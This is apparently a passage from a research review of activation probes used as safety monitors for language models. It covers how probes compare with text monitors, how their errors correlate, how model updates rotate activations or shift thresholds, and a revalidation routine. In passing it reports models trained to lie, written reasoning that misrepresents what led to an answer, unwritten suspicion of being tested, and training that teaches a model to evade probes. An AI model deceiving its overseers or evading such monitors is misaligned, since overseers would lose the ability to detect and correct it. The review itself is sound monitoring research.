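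That result is evidence against a large advantage for internal access, at least for varied questions about small models. An earlier study with the same two models found an advantage on a narrower task, where every question was whether a planted hint had changed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that monitors may need more training data to show an advantage on varied questions. The adapter results fit the second explanation fairly well, since those monitors also had one narrow question to learn.

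### Predicting mistakes from another model's activations

A monitor without access to a model's internal state can also predict its mistakes well, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read the model's own activations, while others read the activations of a different model given the same question. The latter are a kind of text monitor trained on which questions the first model answered correctly.

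On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations clearly outperformed probes on another model's activations only for Gemma 2 9B on factual questions, where the AUROC was about 0.02 higher. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, another model's activations worked about as well. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths problems, so a probe that detects that Gemma will fail can usually predict that Llama will fail too.

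The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage for all three models, of 0.015 to 0.034 when averaged over layers. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which would make sense if it reflected whether the model had retrieved a stored fact. On maths questions there was still no advantage.

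So a model's activations contain some information about its knowledge that other models' activations lack, but that information was of little use by itself. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the published differences imply that the own-activation probes had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57 where the models disagreed. Even at the best layer, the range was about 0.53 to 0.59.

Ashuach and colleagues also gave the model a sentence listing only the names and nouns from each factual question, in place of the question itself. The probes kept 54 to 75 per cent of their advantage over guessing, so much of what they detect is how familiar the model is with the topic. On primary-school maths problems, the probes did no better than guessing after the same change, because the difficulty lies in the calculation and not in words such as "savings account".

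Internal readings have a larger advantage over weaker outside evidence. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) describes a system that stops an agent's run early when it is likely to fail. At the same recall target of 0.95, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B saved 41.6 per cent in an online-shopping task, while a monitor that used simple features of the agent's behaviour saved 9.9 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B in a crafting game, the savings were 42.2 and 24.8 per cent. Adding the behavioural features to the probe did not improve the results. But these features were chosen to need little computation, and the comparison does not include a language model that reads the whole run.

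*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cautions that a probe's clear gain over a text monitor shows predictive value in the setting tested, but is not evidence that the probe has found a privileged or causal state. The text monitor may have been too weak, or the probe may have had better training data.

### Different mistakes

A probe can be worth adding even if it is no better than a text monitor, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they miss the same ones, using both catches no more attacks than using one. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both.

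The same applies when a system averages their scores. If the random error in each score has a variance of 1, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = (1 + ρ) / 2

With ρ = 0.9, the variance falls to 0.95 and the gap between harmful and harmless cases, measured in standard deviations, grows by about 3 per cent. With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls to 0.75 and the gap grows by about 15 per cent.

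Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their monitors ranked attempted jailbreaks. The rankings from a text monitor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated less with those from the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 than with those from a smaller text monitor. As this would predict, adding the probe to the Haiku monitor reduced successful attacks substantially, while adding the smaller text monitor reduced them only modestly. The researchers used the test attacks to choose the weights for combining monitors, but this probably mattered little, since equal weights did almost as well.

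In 2024, before Anthropic's system, *Activation Monitoring* reported that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, a stronger claim than Anthropic's. It also found that probes were harder to fool deliberately than text classifiers.

The researchers trained Anthropic's probe to match the scores of another text monitor, one based on Claude Sonnet 4, so its performance doesn't show that it detects harm that is absent from the text. The probe's mistakes may still differ from the text monitors' because it uses a different model's features and a much simpler calculation, while both text monitors are fine-tuned language models trained in a similar way. A text monitor from an unrelated model family might also make different mistakes, but it would need far more computation than the probe.

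### When written reasoning is no longer enough

Internal readings matter most when the text contains little evidence of why a model acted as it did. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can do better than a probe, as one did on the models trained to lie. Oldfield and colleagues note that monitoring written reasoning works reasonably well for some behaviour but is fragile. Future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. They may also reason entirely in their activations.

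When Karvonen and colleagues ran their method on reasoning models, they found many cases where the cause of the behaviour was not easy to predict from the written reasoning. In some, the reasoning was unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresented what had led to the answer, so a monitor that relied on the text would misidentify the cause. But the three activation tools did not improve predictions for a reasoning model either.

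Developers already use internal readings when the text doesn't answer their question. Karvonen's team points to Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describe using them to investigate whether a model suspects it is being tested, or is thinking about how it will be graded, without writing so. Nobody can check the answers independently, and Anthropic mostly presents them with caution. Karvonen's team therefore sees its own test, where the right answers are known, as a stand-in for such cases, since there is less reason to trust a tool that fails it.

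The stand-in may understate how useful these tools are, however. Similar tools helped in earlier studies of models that researchers had trained to hide something, such as a secret word. The word stood out because it appeared in the tools' output but not in the prompt. In the ordinary conversations, the prompt already contained the cause, so the tools had nothing new to reveal. An unwritten suspicion of being tested could resemble the secret word more than the misleading parameter names. If so, a tool might detect the suspicion even though it can't explain a coding mistake.

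## How new inputs and model updates make a probe wrong

Once a probe is in service, its weights and threshold stay fixed while users bring new kinds of conversation and developers update the model. Either change can make the probe wrong without causing an error message, because the software still receives a list of numbers of the right length and computes a score.

A probe can fail on new inputs because its training examples only partly determine its weights. If all the harmful examples are about chemistry, a probe can do well in training by detecting chemistry, and it may then give a request for malware a low score. The change from short to long prompts, described earlier, is another change in inputs. Updating the model causes a different problem because even the texts used to train the probe then produce different activations.

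### A rotation in two dimensions

In a simplified example, each of a model's activations consists of two numbers. Three harmful prompts, A, B and C, have the activations (5, 5), (5, 0) and (5, -5). Three harmless ones, d, e and f, have (-5, 5), (-5, 0) and (-5, -5). The probe's score is the first number, and the monitor flags any score above 0, so the probe's boundary is the vertical line in the drawing. The developer then trains the model further, which rotates all six activations by about 53 degrees.

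```
      Before update                      After update

              |                              A |
              |                                |
    d         |         A                      |
              |                                |     B
              |                                |
              |                                |
              |                                |             C
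    e         |         B                      |
              |                  d             |
              |                                |
              |                                |
              |                          e     |
    f         |         C                      |
              |                                |
              |                                | f
```

A now has the activation (-1, 7). Its score has fallen from 5 to -1, so the monitor misses it. The score of f has risen from -5 to 1, which causes a false alarm. The AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.89 because one of the nine harmful-harmless pairs is now ranked wrongly, with f scoring higher than A.

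A straight line can still separate the two classes. A new probe that computes 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second gives every harmful prompt a score of 5 and every harmless one a score of -5. The old probe still classifies B and e correctly, with scores of 3 and -3. It misclassifies A and f because the activations also vary in the second number, and the rotation mixes some of that variation into the old probe's score.

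### Covering every kind of conversation

Developers often have a language model write a probe's training conversations, because real examples of harm are scarce. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied how many such conversations a probe needs. The main experiments used probes on Gemma 3 27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from a prompt that described the kinds of conversation in the tests.

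There were 14 test sets with 6,462 conversations in all, and each set represented one kind. Two kinds of instruction-following failure, for example, were refusing a harmless question and answering the previous question instead of the latest one. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the four writers, for different numbers of training examples.

| Target | 10 examples | 80 examples | 590 examples |
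|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful replies | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Following instructions | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Instruction-following might simply be harder to learn. To check, Checkervarty divided the training examples by kind and measured the half-gain size, the number of examples a probe needs to get half the improvement that more data can give it. The last column of the next table shows how much of the improvement remained without training examples of the kind being tested.

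| Target | Half-gain size, tested kind only | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Improvement without the tested kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 | 8 | 95 |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 18 | 90 |
| Following instructions | 11 | 117 | 67 |

Probes learn all three targets about equally fast when they are trained on examples of the right kind, but the targets differ in how much examples of one kind help with other kinds. Checkervarty estimates that this difference accounts for 79 per cent of the gap in half-gain size (on a log scale) between instruction-following and the other two targets, or 66 per cent when the training examples are real.

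More training examples don't make up for a missing kind of example. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote instruction-following examples without a description of the test kinds, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. Training on some kinds can also help a probe detect another kind, but not the other way round. A probe trained on real examples of refusals did little better than guessing on the other five kinds of instruction failure, but training on those five gave 85 per cent of the possible improvement on refusals.

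Checkervarty suggests a rule for estimating how many examples a new target needs. Let K be the number of kinds and T the typical AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. The half-gain size for a single kind is then multiplied by

R = 1 + 2 × (K - 1) × (1 - T)

If one kind fully covers the others, T and R are both 1. If no kind helps with any other, T is 0.5 and R is K. For real instruction-following examples, K is 6 and T is 0.59, so R is 5.1. A single kind had a half-gain size of 17, and multiplying that by R gives an estimate of 87 for the mixture. The measured value was 75. The estimate of R was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets with real examples, but on only 8 of 13 with synthetic ones. The half-gain sizes are rough, since the uncertainty spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the learning curves.

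### A handful of positive examples

For some kinds of harm, such as deception, a developer may have only a few confirmed cases (positives) but thousands of ordinary ones (negatives). In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether adding more negatives to the training set helps. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect spam emails and on Llama 3.3 70B to detect dishonest answers in MASK, the honesty test mentioned earlier. They compared training sets that had equal numbers of positives and negatives with sets that had the same positives but many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

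With such unequal numbers, a probe could get a low loss by classifying every example as negative. The researchers therefore gave the two classes equal total weight in the loss for linear probes. With five spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counts as much as 350 ordinary emails.

The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five best probe designs. The last column is the change in the share of positives caught at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

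| Test | Positive examples in training | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Dishonest answers | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | -3.1 |
| Spam text messages | 50 to 150 | -0.011 | -5.9 |

When probes trained only on emails were tested on text messages, the extra negatives mostly made their results worse. A probe probably learns from these negatives how ordinary emails vary, which is of limited use for ordinary text messages.

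Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small OpenAI model write more spam. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the share of spam caught by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the real ones. Ten or twenty times as many positives gave worse results, probably because the probes began to learn the model's writing style. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar.

The tests were fairly easy. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and the researchers kept only examples that the model answered correctly. They also picked the five designs with the best results, which makes the averages look slightly better than they should.

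Both studies suggest that a probe can learn one kind of case from very few examples. Checkervarty's half-gain sizes of 7 to 17 include both classes, so they correspond to about four to nine positive examples. Both studies also found that adding examples of a familiar kind can fail to improve a probe's performance on an unfamiliar kind, or even make it worse. A developer who can add another hundred examples should therefore look for missing kinds before generating variations on those already in the set.

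### Quantization and fine-tuning

Companies often change a model after release. They may quantize it (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory) or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and "refusal compliance", which means telling unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe.

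Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, and the other seven used LoRA, a type of adapter. Duan trained one adapter on general instructions, one on safe refusals and one on removing personal data, then tested each both as separate weights and merged into the model. For the last update, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on a model that was already quantized.

Each test cell is one probe on one updated model. With six layers and five random training subsets, there were

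2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880

possible cells. Three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops (%) | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | -0.002 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | -0.006 | 3.3 | 0 |
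| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | -0.006 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | -0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | -0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| QLoRA | 240 | -0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Quantization is designed to leave the model's outputs nearly unchanged, which seems to keep the activations from changing much too, while fine-tuning is meant to change the model. Separate and merged adapters gave almost identical results, so the drops came from the new weights and not from how the software applied them. This similarity also means that the number of cells overstates the amount of independent evidence. All the fine-tuning results come from only four adapters per model, tested with many layers and training subsets.

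The results also varied widely between monitors:

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops (%) | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | -0.089 | 57.1 | 28.4 |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | -0.024 | 35.9 | 4.3 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | -0.014 | 21.0 | 4.0 |
| Refusal compliance | 0.993 | -0.005 | 7.9 | 0 |

The personal-data probes were the weakest to begin with, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model on that subject. But three of the seven trained it on safety, and the refusal probes barely got worse, so training a model on a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe for it. For harmful requests, the median change in AUROC was small, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the share of harmful requests the probes caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

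### Lost or moved

A probe could fail after an update because the model no longer represents the property, or because it represents it along a different direction. Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations, and these recovered a median of 98.1 per cent of the lost AUROC across 42 cells.

Duan then repaired the old probes without using any labels. The method, called realignment, runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finds a table of numbers A that turns each new activation into roughly the old one:

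old activation ≈ A × new activation

The old probe then scores A × x instead of x. In the two-dimensional example, A is the rotation back. It replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, -0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂), which returns prompt A from (-1, 7) to (5, 5). For a linear probe, realignment adds no work at run time, because

w · (A x) = (Aᵀ w) · x

so a developer can compute the new weights Aᵀw once. In the example, w is (1, 0) and Aᵀw is (0.6, 0.8), the same weights as the new probe, found without labels.

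Duan tried this on 216 cells and repaired all 111 that needed it. Some of these repairs may not mean much, because a cell counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would count as repaired even if realignment did nothing. The scores are more convincing. Realignment brought the personal-data probes back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmful-request probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse.

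Rearranging the numbers in each activation could not have restored a signal that fine-tuning had erased, so the signal in these tests had mostly moved. But Duan, the sole author, tested only models far smaller than those most people use, and does not claim to show how the result generalises to other models or which internal directions moved.

The probe in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) needs no map. It takes as input the angles between an input's activation and those of a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. If an update rotates all activations together, the angles stay the same and so does the score. After an update, the developer only has to run the anchors through the new model. These probes degraded less than standard ones after updates. They could also work on an unrelated model, though less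 well. On one safety dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.949 on the original model to 0.864 on others, even with the most transferable probe.

### Probes that survived

Larger model updates do not always cause larger drops in probe performance. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He ran the probes unchanged on two successors of each model, a chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In the successors' internal state, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by -0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set and by -0.015 to +0.053 on independent prompts.

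A rotation of θ degrees leaves a fraction cos θ of the separation along the old direction, so a rotation of 35 degrees leaves 82 per cent. In the reasoning models, the old probe kept more than this, between 88 and 98 per cent. Part of the rotation was towards directions along which the prompts hardly vary, so there was little of the mixing that misplaced A and f.

The choice of test probably explains some of the difference from Duan's results. Tsatsos used XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe ones with similar wording. Duan's refusal test, the most stable of the four, also came from XSTest. It may also matter that Duan read only the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes that detect information about who wrote a text. It found that probes trained before the model's chat training kept working on the tokens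 of the text but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer.

A probe can keep working after a model update and still perform poorly on new inputs. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the independent prompts that sounded harmful but were benign.

### When only the threshold fails

An update can also make the monitor useless without changing how the probe ranks prompts. Suppose it adds 6 to the first number of every activation in the left-hand drawing. The harmful prompts then score 11 and the harmless ones 1. The AUROC is still 1, but the monitor flags every prompt because both scores are above the threshold of 0.

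Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and kept it fixed after the update. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case, the chat version of Mistral 7B, the false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. A later update of the chat version had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts caught from 74 to 37 per cent, and the AUROC again barely changed. None of the 18 probes needed attention by Duan's criteria.

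Probes got worse mostly in comparisons that began with a base model, one without chat training. The rate at least doubled in eight of those nine comparisons. It changed that much in three of the nine that ended with a newer or further-trained chat model. The two groups also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

Realignment did not reliably solve this problem. With one way of fitting the map, the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and with another it was that far off in 13 of them. Choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in the nine comparisons that used it. But a new threshold can't correct how the probe ranks prompts. On Mistral, the probe caught 35 per cent of harmful prompts with the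 new threshold, compared with 40 per cent before the update.

These failures were side effects of ordinary updates, but training can also teach a model to evade probes.

### A revalidation routine

These results suggest a routine for a developer who updates a model that a probe is monitoring:

1. Before the update, store harmless prompts that resemble real traffic, labelled harmful prompts of every known kind, and the old model's activations on both. Realignment needs the old activations, and the old model may no longer be running.
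2. After the update, run the harmless prompts through the new model and count how many the probe flags at the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, this count identified 94 per cent of cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 2 per cent. It wrongly raised an alarm in 11 per cent of the other cases.
3. Run the labelled harmful prompts too. Compute the AUROC and the share caught at the threshold, separately for each kind.
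4. If the ranking is intact but the false positive rate has moved, choose a new threshold from the harmless prompts.
5. If the ranking is worse, realign the probe, choose a new threshold and repeat the tests.
6. If the results are still poor, train a new probe on the new model's activations. The labelled texts can be reused.

Duan recommends a full check after every fine-tuning and only spot checks after quantization. A company with hundreds of probes could also predict which are most likely to fail and test those first. Duan's predictor was more accurate than simple averages for kinds of update it was not trained on, but only slightly more accurate for a model it was not trained on.

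The test sets have to be large enough to set the threshold reliably. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* describes a web-agent test with only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to set a threshold even for a false positive rate of 10 per cent. If none of the 23 cases raised an alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a developer would need about 300 harmless cases with no alarms.

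Developers can use stored prompts to detect changes in the model, but to detect changes in its users, someone has to regularly label a sample of recent traffic, including conversations the probe scored low. If the probe does badly on a new kind of conversation, retraining it with ten or twenty labelled examples of that kind may improve it a lot. The developer should then test the retrained probe on the older kinds too and choose its threshold again.
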